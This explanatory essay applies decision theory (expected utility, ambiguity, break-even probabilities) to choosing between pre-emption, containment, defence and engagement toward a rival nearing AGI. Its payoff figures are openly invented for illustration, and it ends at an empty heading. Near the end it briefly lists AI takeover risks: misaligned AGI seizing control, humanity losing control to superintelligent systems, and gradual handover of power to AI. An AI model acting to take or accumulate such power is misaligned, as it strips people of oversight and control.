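# Choosing an AI strategy when a rival's aims are unknown: expected utility, robust methods and precaution

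## The problem and the terms it needs

Choosing a strategy towards someone whose aims are unclear is an old problem in decision theory, game theory and international relations. In AI, it arises when a government or company (the chooser) learns that a rival may be close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A rival here is another state, company or AI system whose aims the chooser does not know and whose AI capabilities could harm the chooser. AGI might let its owner overpower everyone else, or it might do much less. The chooser has to act before learning how much power AGI would give the rival and what the rival would do with it.

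*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise at RAND, an American policy research institute. The exercise opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend US$200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months, and players advise the President. Players who gave less weight to threats to humanity than to the threat of falling behind China wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an entente with it.

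Both camps were trading safety against control, meaning the chooser's power to shape later events and correct its own mistakes. Pre-emption means acting first to disable the rival's AI programme. It keeps a great deal of control if it works, but may start a war whether it works or not. Containment slows the programme without an attack, for instance through export controls. It protects a lead with less danger than pre-emption, though a cornered rival may retaliate. Defence makes the chooser harder to harm but leaves the rival's programme running. Engagement means seeking agreements, verification or mutual restraint. It lowers the chance of war but makes the chooser's future depend partly on whether the rival keeps its word.

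States have sometimes deliberately given up some control to gain safety. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) argues that the United States might gain by credibly giving up the option of using AI to threaten other nations' survival, because its adversaries would then have less reason to attack first. The paper cites the Cold War as a precedent, when the United States at several points designed its nuclear forces to prioritize strategic stability over the ability to win a nuclear war.

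### Options, states and expected utility

Decision theorists write a choice down as a table. Each row is an option, something the chooser can do. Each column is a state of the world, something outside the chooser's control that affects the result. Each cell holds the outcome of one option in one state, and the payoff is the number that measures how good that outcome is. If the numbers also capture how strongly the chooser prefers one outcome to another, so that they can guide choices between gambles, they are utilities. A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that, on the usual reading, measures the chooser's degree of belief that a state obtains. The expected utility of an option is then the average of its utilities, with each state weighted by its probability:

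EU(option) = sum over states of P(state) × U(option, state)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If she takes it, she stays dry but has to carry it, which has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains, so the expected utility is 5. If she leaves it, she gets wet in rain (utility 0) and otherwise walks dry with nothing to carry (utility 10), so the expected utility is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. She should take the umbrella because that has the higher expected utility.

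If her ranking of the three outcomes stays the same but the utilities become 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet and 8 for dry and free, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. The advice changes from taking it to leaving it. An analyst therefore has to say how much worse war is than losing a technological lead, not just that it is worse. She can choose any zero point and unit for the scale, because doubling every utility and adding 3, for example, never changes which option has the higher expected utility.

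*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) points out that whoever draws up such a table must already have thought of every option worth considering and every contingency that matters. The standard formula also works best when the options and the states are independent, as when carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather. That assumption is often false when dealing with a rival.

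### Risk, ambiguity and deep uncertainty

A forecast of rain with probability 0.6 can rest on a long record of similar days. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases like this, in which people know the distribution of outcomes in a group of instances, by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for the remaining cases, which are so nearly unique that nobody can assemble a group of instances to count.

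Knight drew a more careful conclusion from this distinction than later writers, who often treat it as proof that uncertain cases call for different conduct. He thought the distinction makes no difference to behaviour when only a single instance is at issue, because a person turns an opinion into something like "a successes in b trials" and feels towards it as towards any other probability. He doubted that an intelligent person would treat any decision as wholly isolated, except perhaps one that staked a whole fortune or a life. A nuclear-armed state considering an attack on another is close to that exception, so on Knight's own account, being able to measure the odds might make no practical difference there.

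Frank Ramsey in 1926 and Leonard Savage in 1954 made the point precise. They showed that if a person's choices among bets satisfy a few consistency conditions, an observer can infer her degrees of belief as probabilities, even for a unique event, so Knight's uncertainty reduces to risk.

Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) contains the best-known challenge to this programme. Urn I holds 100 balls, red and black, in a ratio the subject does not know. Urn II holds exactly 50 of each. A correct bet pays $100. Within either urn, people typically do not care which colour they bet on. Yet most of them would rather bet on red from Urn II than on red from Urn I, and likewise for black. No probabilities fit this pattern, because the chances of red and black in Urn I would each have to be less than a half and still add up to one.

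His other example needs a single urn, with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III. I and II pay the same if the ball is yellow, and so do III and IV. Under Savage's sure-thing principle, a payoff that two options share should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. For the common preferences to fit a single set of probabilities, red would have to be both more likely and less likely than black.

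Ellsberg's evidence was informal. He collected answers to hypothetical questions, though he could cite supporting results from an almost identical experiment by John Chipman. The answers carry weight because many people who understood the principle and had been committed to it, including Savage himself, reconsidered their choices that violated it and decided to keep them. Others, including Paul Samuelson, stuck to the axioms, and Howard Raiffa thought people needed more drill in obeying them. The urn problems therefore show that many thoughtful people violate the axioms, but don't settle whether they are right to do so.

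The subjects were reacting to what Ellsberg called ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Ambiguity depends on the amount, type and reliability of the information and on how much the sources agree. It can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the reports conflict. Ellsberg listed the results of research and development and "the tactics of an unfamiliar opponent" as likely to be ambiguous, and a rival's AGI programme involves both.

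Still, Ellsberg's subjects knew how an urn works and what $100 was worth to them. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which people may lack even that much. Analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model that describes how the main forces in the situation interact;
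- the probabilities of the key variables;
- the value of the possible outcomes.

The words "cannot agree" matter, since a cabinet can face deep uncertainty even if every minister in it feels sure.

A rival's approach to AGI meets every one of these conditions. The model is uncertain, since Patell and Guest think it far from clear that AGI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage, by which they mean the ability to secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. Mitre and Predd, in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, describe the threshold to AGI as unknown and potentially unknowable. There is no agreed probability for what the rival would do, and the RAND players could not agree on how to weigh falling behind China against threats to humanity. Lempert and colleagues recommend robust strategies for such cases. These strategies do reasonably well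 compared with the alternatives over a wide range of plausible futures, though they may not be the best in any of them.

### Why a rival's aims are a hard case

In the simplest version of the problem, the rival has one of two sets of aims, or types. It is either restrained and keeps to a deal, or aggressive and uses any decisive advantage it gets. Let *h* be the probability that the rival is aggressive. This probability is harder to estimate than the chance of rain or the contents of Urn I.

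No state has ever gained sole possession of AGI, so there are no past cases from which to estimate how a rival would behave with it. A rival's ordinary record is weaker evidence than it looks, because how a state behaves while others can constrain it may reveal little about how it would behave once AI had freed it from that constraint. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem.

The rival also has reason to hide its type. If the gains from a decisive advantage are large enough, an aggressive rival can feign restraint, wait until it has the advantage and then break its word. Suppose the rival publicly promises never to use AGI against its neighbours. If an aggressive rival would make that promise as readily as a restrained one, the promise leaves *h* unchanged under Bayes' rule. Evidence changes *h* only to the extent that the two types would act differently. Ellsberg remarked that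 a subject can always ask herself whether the experimenter has rigged the urn, and an intelligence analyst should likewise ask whether the rival has staged the evidence.

*Epistemic Disturbance in the Graph Model for Conflict Resolution* (2026) models concealment formally. A rival is hedging if exactly two of its types are "live", meaning the observer still considers them possible. When there is evidence both for and against a type, some observers keep it live and others drop it, so two analysts with the same evidence can disagree about which types are possible. The paper includes a proof that, for an observer who keeps such types live, hedging makes credible every countermove that either type would want to make. Such an observer will see at least as many positions that are wiser not to leave as it would if it knew the rival's type. The theorem compares only the observer's judgements, so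 it does not show that hedging benefits the rival.

Aims can also change. Leaders leave office or change their minds, and a state that was content with its place may want more once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. The chooser may cause some of the change. Patell and Guest warn that adversaries may become more likely to take extreme preventive action if they see American AI development as a severe enough threat. Whether a frightened rival has acquired new aims or is acting on old ones in new circumstances makes little difference to the table. Either way, the choice of a row has changed the probabilities of the columns, so an analyst can no longer estimate a single value of *h* in advance and apply it to every option.

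Even the chooser's own reports may be biased. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government separate the body that tracks adversaries' progress from the teams that build AGI, because the builders may have an incentive to exaggerate that progress to justify going faster. The warning concerns the rival's capabilities, but the same incentive could also inflate an estimate of *h*.

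### What makes a choice rational

If the walker leaves her umbrella at home and the day stays dry, she gets a utility of 10 instead of 5. With the first set of utilities, she still chose badly and was lucky. Decision theorists judge a choice by what the chooser believed and wanted at the time, so a good choice can still end in disaster.

Hindsight is an especially poor guide to pre-emption. A state that destroys a rival's programme never learns what the rival would have done with it, so even afterwards nobody can say whether the attack averted a catastrophe or was needless. If the state holds back instead, it does find out, possibly by suffering the catastrophe. The mistakes that become visible will therefore tend to be decisions to hold back.

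The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the usual standard as a minimal account of rationality. It requires the chooser's beliefs and preferences to fit together, but sets aside whether the beliefs are reasonable. A leader convinced without evidence that *h* is 0.99 could therefore order an attack and still meet this standard. For a choice to be right given what was known, *h* must also be supported by the evidence.

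### Decisions against nature and games

All of this treats the rival rather like the weather, which doesn't react to our choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* illustrates the difference with an example. Someone kicking a rock down a hill needs to consider its mass and the slope, while someone kicking a person down a hill must also consider that the person may see the kick coming and dodge it or kick back.

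In the same article, a traveller wants to cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, the second carries a 10% chance of death from falling rocks, and the third a 20% chance of a cobra bite. This is a decision against nature. The traveller can learn the risks by studying the rocks and snakes, and he takes the safe bridge. The problem changes if an armed pursuer is on the far bank and can catch him only by waiting at the bridge he uses. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he considers the one with the rocks. She can foresee that too, which seems to favour the cobra bridge, until he realises that she can also predict that choice. He can't settle on a probability for where she waits, because she decides by anticipating his reasoning. That makes the problem a game. Game theorists have a solution for it, but the traveller can't find it by looking up the odds.

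*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a game of this general kind between the United States and China. An analyst who instead fixes *h* and compares the options is taking a shortcut. This does least harm when the rival's aims are already settled and the rival cannot anticipate the move. It is much harder to defend for a policy like export controls, which lasts for years and which the rival can observe throughout.

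## Laying out the options, the rivals and the outcomes

Even with the shortcut of a fixed *h*, an analyst still has to decide what goes into the table's rows, columns and cells. The rows are hard to define because most published AI strategies put several kinds of action under one name. The proposals below all concern states, though the rival could also be an AI system.

### Pre-emption

Strategists often distinguish a pre-emptive attack, which responds to an imminent threat, from a preventive attack, which responds to a threat that may arrive later. Here "pre-emption" covers both, because a chooser that can't tell how close a rival is to AGI can't tell which kind of attack it would be launching. Such attacks range from corrupting a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to bombing a data centre.

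Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal in 2025. They expect a great power to sabotage any rival project that seems about to produce artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Fear of sabotage would deter each side from racing to build ASI. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction (MAD). They argue that it is the default and that governments should work to stabilise it.

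Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops ASI (about 70%).
2. Given that, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. Given both, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

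Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which is the chance that AI is delayed by at least six months and America also gives way. Delaney describes it as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months, but step 2 already includes that delay, so on these figures the chance of the delay is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%.

Each figure is a personal judgement, and Delaney collects serious arguments on both sides. A small lead might grow quickly once AI automates AI research, but even an ASI might not disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and dozens of surviving warheads would still be a deterrent. China might not trust an all-powerful United States to leave the Chinese government in place, but it would also fear retaliation for missile strikes on American soil. The United States might prefer a settlement to a world war, or it might move its data centres underground and continue its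 AI work.

In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised MAIM soon after it appeared, and Mazarr restates the case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's soil without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to start one. A state that reached superintelligence quickly enough could also block the attack. Worst of all, two states watching each other for an undefined moment of danger would be ready to attack at the slightest provocation.

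Mazarr also doubts the moment would come. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single advance would offer complete dominance. He grants that leaders who believed otherwise might still be tempted to attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) had already answered the earlier critique in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the danger comes from the race to ASI itself, since states with poor intelligence would be tempted to strike early with or without a written doctrine. MAIM would add an agreed ladder of escalation, talks about red lines, and verification. Their proposed red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. They say most projections put ASI months to years after that point, which leaves time to act. They add that vague lines can also deter. American generals have said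 they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and rivals seem unwilling to test that threshold.

This disagreement arises partly because the two sides are discussing different kinds of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the leading data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily and that security at most AI companies is lax, so sabotaging a particular training run looks feasible. Mazarr means disabling a national programme spread over hundreds of sites. The easier attack would delay the rival, while the one that might remove the threat could start a nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

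### Containment

In practice, containment mostly means keeping advanced chips from the rival. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, tightening the rules at some times and loosening them at others. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, which Nvidia had weakened to comply with earlier limits, then allowed sales again within months. That December it agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 as well. The containment row therefore stands for a general policy of restriction rather than a particular list of chips.

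The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes the purpose of American policy as slowing Chinese companies' development of advanced models. Restricting chips is a good way to do this because theft can't replace them. A laggard might steal a leading model, but Delaney notes that China's shortage of computing power might keep it uncompetitive even with the same models. Hendrycks and Khoja think a powerful state could cut off a rival's supply of top AI hardware for months or even years, because the supply chains are so easily disrupted. Even on that estimate, containment would only delay the rival's programme.

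Successful containment can also make a rival more dangerous. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI because it can't otherwise compete. Very effective export controls would move China closer to Russia's position. According to the Cairo Review's essay, the contest has also held up work on an international framework for safe AI.

### Defence

A decision-maker can defend itself without knowing what its rival wants. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy is meant to avoid disaster whatever course AGI takes and to keep leaders' long-term options open, not to win or slow the race to AGI. Keeping those options open is much of what control means here.

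This approach follows Cold War nuclear strategy, in which a force that could survive a first strike did not need to fire early. In Mazarr's examples of the AI equivalent, a government could hide and disperse AI infrastructure, build in spare capacity, strengthen the cybersecurity of critical services and practise running them while damaged. It would also keep enough ability to retaliate that no attacker could expect to go unpunished.

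Some of this spending is useful even if the rival never attacks. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, measures success in AI by net benefits, the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. A country that copes well with accidents does better on that measure whatever its rivals intend.

Defence is weakest if ASI is as powerful as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. They argue that a state with vastly better AI could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than anyone else, so its opponents would still be preparing for one weapon when it was already building another.

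### Engagement

Engagement can range from a hotline to a treaty with inspectors. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to pre-empt each other's AI progress and work together on dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, but he sees the pledges as a base for further confidence-building.

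Patell and Guest work out what could make such a promise believable. In their model, a state with hidden aims is about to gain a decisive advantage, and a second state must decide whether to attack first. An aggressive first state would gain *V* by using its advantage but lose *m* by breaking a promise not to, so it keeps the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. In that case, aggressive and non-aggressive states both make the promise and keep it, so the second state can hold back without learning which type it faces.

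Spending *m* up front does not have this effect. An aggressive state then ends up with *V* − *m* if it uses its advantage and −*m* if it doesn't. Because *m* is lost either way, the state still uses its advantage.

It is hard to find a penalty large enough to stop a dominant state from breaking its word. Loss of reputation probably won't be enough, because such a state may stop caring what others think of it. Patell and Guest consider placing assets in escrow, which the state would then forfeit. They also consider building AI systems that refuse to help threaten another country's survival. But developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably, and the other side would have to be confident that no secret system existed. A chooser could ask a rival for the same guarantees that Patell and Guest suggest America give.

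Governments have so far agreed to much more modest steps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced in September 2026 a dialogue that would meet by November. The two countries also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested several subjects for the talks, including uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

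Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that by 11 November Bessent was saying the United States had established the dialogue and the two countries were setting up the channel. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo explains that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build. The engagement row in the table below assumes a stronger agreement that restricts both sides and includes some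 verification.

### Strategies that mix the options

Governments rarely choose only one option. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang combine the threat of sabotage with limits on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to stay competitive, and Hendrycks and Khoja also stress verification. Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, combines mutual restraint, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience.

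Conflicts between the parts of packages like these can be easy to miss. Mazarr wants to harden data centres because a state that could not lose its AI programme to a first strike would have less to fear. Under MAIM, hardening is a problem because the threat of sabotage deters only if sabotage would succeed, so Hendrycks and Khoja advise against hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney goes further and notes that a supporter of MAIM has reason to build data centres in remote places and to stop short of the strictest cybersecurity. A government that promised both deterrence by sabotage and resilience could be funding policies that undermine each other.

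MAIM also combines the threat of an attack with the attack itself. A threat that works without an attack is far better than an attack, but how often it works depends on how the rival reacts. The pre-emption row in the table represents only the attack.

Some measures fit almost any package. Delaney recommends research on verification and on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) whether one prefers MAIM or an American race to ASI.

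### The payoff table

The running example keeps the four options separate and uses numbers invented to illustrate the methods. The chooser scores each outcome from 0 for catastrophe to 100 for the best outcome, and the scores already include any weight the chooser gives to control. In every column, the rival could gain a decisive advantage if nobody interfered, so the columns differ only in the rival's aims.

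| Option | Restrained rival | Aggressive rival |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-empt | 20 | 50 |
| Contain | 55 | 40 |
| Defend | 70 | 30 |
| Engage | 90 | 5 |

The first row could come from assuming that an attack has a 60% chance of working and otherwise leads to a war worth 5. Against an aggressive rival, success removes a real danger and is worth 80, so the payoff is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 5 = 50. Against a restrained rival, success destroys a programme that threatened nobody and makes an enemy of a state that would have kept a deal. If that is worth 30, the payoff is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20.

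Containment scores 55 against a restrained rival. The chooser avoids war and keeps its lead, but it gives up trade and damages relations with a state it could have worked with. Containment scores 40 against an aggressive rival, because delaying the rival is valuable but the rival may retaliate or find other suppliers.

Defence scores 70 against a restrained rival. It provokes the rival less and, as Jackson's argument suggests, has uses of its own, but the chooser forgoes the gains from a deal. It scores 30 against an aggressive rival, whose programme continues at full speed, because good defences limit the harm but may not stop a weapon that nobody foresaw.

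Engagement with a restrained rival scores only 10 points below the best outcome. Both sides can go slowly and check their systems, but they lose those points because they have to accept inspections and share control. An aggressive rival uses the deal as cover until it has a decisive advantage. The chooser is then at the rival's mercy, an outcome worth 5 because it might just stop short of catastrophe.

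One option dominates another if it does at least as well against both types and better against at least one. No option in this table dominates another, because the two columns rank the options in opposite orders. The choice therefore depends on what the chooser believes about the rival or on how the chooser handles not knowing.

Different assumptions could rule out an option before that question comes up. If the attack's chance of success falls below about 47% and everything else in the example stays fixed, pre-emption is worth less than 40 even against an aggressive rival, and containment dominates it. Someone who accepts Mazarr's view of how hard such an attack would be could therefore reject pre-emption without estimating *h*. The running table keeps its values of 20 and 50, so that pre-emption can still be the best option.

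### Framing errors

Helgeson's warning about overlooked options applies to the debate over MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja state that countries can't trust rivals not to use ASI against them. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the option of deliberately building trust by demonstrating restraint. The running table also has no row for speeding up the chooser's own programme, which some of the RAND players wanted, or for giving up superintelligence altogether or waiting to learn more.

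Rival types can overlap. A state might keep every deal it signs but use any decisive advantage its deals don't forbid. Such a state is both restrained and aggressive by the definitions given earlier, so the probabilities of the two types could add up to more than one. The running example prevents this by assuming that any deal forbids the use of a decisive advantage. The two types still leave out a state that cheats on a deal because it is frightened but would never use a decisive advantage. An analyst who thinks the rival might be like that needs a third column.

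A third mistake is to infer a rival's intent from its capability. A huge new data centre shows that a rival will be able to do more, but a restrained rival might build one too. Patell and Guest separate three claims that a US adversary might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that America is on track to get one, and that America would use it to threaten the adversary's survival. If an analyst assigns these claims probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each assuming the previous ones hold, the chance that all three are true is only 0.06.

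In the running example, *h* corresponds only to the third question, because the table is built on assumed answers to the other two. If those answers are seriously in doubt, the table needs separate columns for them. Otherwise the 5 for engaging an aggressive rival will be too low, since a rival that never gains a decisive advantage can do much less harm.

Lastly, a payoff may already include a guess about the rival's type. Suppose an analyst lowers the payoff of engaging with a restrained rival from 90 to 60 because the rival might turn out to be aggressive. If *h* is 0.5, the expected utility of engagement drops from 47.5 to 32.5, although nothing about a restrained rival has changed. The analyst has counted the risk of aggression twice, in the payoff and in *h*.

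A cell's payoff can include probabilities about things other than the rival's type, such as the chance that an attack works. Delaney, for example, values an American race to ASI by multiplying the chance of solving alignment by the worth of a future that America dominates. Such averages hide bad outcomes. The 50 for pre-empting an aggressive rival includes a 40% chance of a war worth 5, which matters to anyone whose decision rule depends on the worst case. To check that a payoff contains no guess about the rival's type, the analyst can ask whether it would change if a perfectly reliable spy revealed that type.

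## Ranking the options by expected utility

For any value of *h*, ranking the four options takes only arithmetic. Engagement has a utility of 90 with probability 1 − *h* and 5 with probability *h*, so its expected utility is 90(1 − *h*) + 5*h*, or 90 − 85*h*. The same calculation gives the expected utilities of the other three options.

| Option | Expected utility | Best when *h* is |
|---|---|---|
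| Engage | 90 − 85*h* | below 0.44 |
| Defend | 70 − 40*h* | 0.44 to 0.60 |
| Contain | 55 − 15*h* | 0.60 to 0.78 |
| Pre-empt | 20 + 30*h* | above 0.78 |

The payoffs are invented, so these thresholds illustrate the method and are not advice about any real rival.

### Break-even probabilities

Each threshold is a break-even probability, the value of *h* at which two options have the same expected utility. Engagement and defence break even when 90 − 85*h* = 70 − 40*h*, which gives *h* = 20/45, or about 0.44.

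The same thresholds can be found by comparing what each switch loses if the rival is restrained with what it gains if the rival is aggressive. Switching from engagement to defence loses 20 points in the first case and gains 25 in the second, so it raises expected utility once the odds of aggression, *h*/(1 − *h*), exceed 20/25. Switching from containment to pre-emption loses 35 points and gains only 10, so it requires odds above 3.5 to 1, which is why the last threshold is as high as 0.78.

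Break-even points are useful because it is much easier to say whether *h* is above 0.78 than to say what *h* is. Two ministers who put *h* at 0.1 and 0.4 should both favour engagement, despite their disagreement about the rival. Estimates of 0.58 and 0.62 favour different options, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference. At 0.62, the expected utility of defence is 45.2 and that of containment is 45.7. Mistakes lose more utility further from a threshold. If *h* is 0.3, engagement has an expected utility of 64.5 and pre-emption 29.

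We can also use the calculation to infer a probability from a choice. On these payoffs, a government that attacks is acting as if *h* were above 0.78, even if nobody in it has estimated *h*. Its critics can then ask what evidence supports a probability that high.

Leaving out options changes the thresholds. If a cabinet considers only engagement and pre-emption, the two break even at *h* = 0.61, and an analyst who puts *h* at 0.65 would recommend an attack. But at 0.61 each is worth about 38, while containment and defence are each worth about 46.

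The thresholds also depend on the payoffs, sometimes heavily. Pre-emption's payoffs of 20 and 50 are based on a 60% chance that an attack works. If the chance were 50%, they would fall to 17.5 and 42.5, and pre-emption would be best only above 0.94. If it were 80%, they would rise to 25 and 65, pre-emption would be best above 0.56, and containment would never be best. So people may disagree about whether to attack because they disagree about how reliable sabotage is, even if they talk only about the rival's intentions.

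### The price of control

The payoffs already include a judgement about how much control is worth compared with safety. To make that judgement explicit, an analyst can use the standard gamble, a method based on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's work on utility in the 1940s. The analyst asks the chooser to pick between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst otherwise, then varies *p* until the chooser has no preference between the two. On a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, that value of *p* is the utility of the certain outcome.

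Suppose the best outcome is reaching AGI first, the worst is catastrophe, and the certain outcome is a safe second place, in which the rival gets there first and no catastrophe follows. A leader might be indifferent between a safe second place and a gamble with a 90% chance of the best outcome (*p* = 0.9) and a 10% chance of the worst. She then values a safe second place at 0.9, on a scale where catastrophe is 0 and reaching AGI first is 1. The 10% is the largest risk of catastrophe she would accept for the chance to come first, and it measures how much she values control. People often answer such questions inconsistently, and no leader has experienced these outcomes, so the analyst should ask in several ways.

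Suppose, again with invented numbers, that racing to AGI brings catastrophe with probability 0.25 and otherwise gives a 0.7 chance of being first. Restraint brings catastrophe with probability 0.05 and otherwise gives a 0.3 chance of being first. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of each result.

| Choice | Catastrophe | First place | Safe second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.25 | 0.525 | 0.225 |
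| Restrain | 0.05 | 0.285 | 0.665 |

If first place is worth 1, catastrophe 0 and a safe second place *u*, then

EU(race) = 0.525 + 0.225*u*

EU(restrain) = 0.285 + 0.665*u*

Racing is better only if 0.24 > 0.44*u*, so *u* must be below about 0.55. To prefer racing, the chooser must be willing to accept about a 45% chance of catastrophe to be sure of first place.

That figure is higher than the 20-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe might suggest, because racing takes 44 points away from the chance of a safe second place. Of those points, 24 go to first place and 20 to catastrophe. Whoever races is in effect swapping a safe second place for a standard gamble with a 55% chance of coming first and a 45% chance of catastrophe.

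### Fear of the rival's lead and fear of the race

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the case for racing before arguing against it. Supporters of racing believe that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who controls it, and that another country is racing or soon will be. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent supporter, wrote that "the free world's very survival will be at stake." This view corresponds to a low *u* in the calculation. At *u* = 0.2, racing is worth 0.57 and restraint about 0.42.

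Others worry more about the race itself. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers: a rival might overtake the racer, the race might start a war, and humanity might lose control to AI systems far more intelligent than people. Coming first protects a country only from being overtaken. The other two belong in the first column of the table, where they count against racing no matter how badly the chooser thinks of the rival.

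A person can therefore oppose racing without trusting the rival, or support it without much fear of the rival. Someone who values a safe second place at only *u* = 0.2 should still choose restraint if the probability that racing causes catastrophe is above 0.45. Someone who puts that probability at 0.10 should race unless *u* is above about 0.87. If racing and restraint carried the same risk of catastrophe, racing would be better for any *u* below 1.

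Much of the expert disagreement is about one of these two quantities. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage argues that fierce competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences get worse as AI becomes more capable. Sarah Kreps sees the main danger in a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other. On her view, a faster and more transparent race could be safer. If she is right, the gap between 0.25 and 0.05 is too large and might even have the wrong sign. But the benefit she describes depends on transparency, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect racing to encourage secrecy.

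James Fearon's chapter in the same volume is relevant to *u*. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in a strike or defend perfectly against its weapons. If he is right, a country that came second but kept its nuclear weapons would still be safe from invasion, and second place would be worth much more than Aschenbrenner fears.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue about both quantities. They list five catastrophic risks of AI development:

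- misaligned AGI takes over;
- someone uses aligned AGI to dominate the world;
- fear of a rival's AGI leads to preventive war;
- a series of disruptions ends in collapse;
- people gradually hand over power to AI systems.

Five independent risks of just under 6% each would give a total of 25%. Solving alignment would directly remove only the first, leaving a total of about 21%. Supporters of racing reply that more capable AI systems help researchers solve alignment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability. They also argue that a small lead may not give a decisive advantage and that the country in second place can steal the leader's models. They mention that human extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but leave this out of their payoffs. Here it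 supports a *u* well above 0, and it may decide the choice for some choosers.

The second risk on their list is that a rival uses AGI to dominate the world. If the analyst counts this as a catastrophe, it must not also lower the value of a "safe" second place, because that would count the same harm twice.

Since *u* depends on how the winner behaves, it also depends on *h*. Suppose, as in the engagement row of the running table, that second place is worth 0.9 behind a restrained rival and 0.05 behind an aggressive one. Then *u* = 0.9 − 0.85*h*, and racing becomes the better choice once *h* exceeds about 0.42. This calculation holds everything else fixed, including the rival's decision whether to race. Strategic models of the race treat that decision as a response to the chooser's.

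### Maximising the chance of an acceptable outcome

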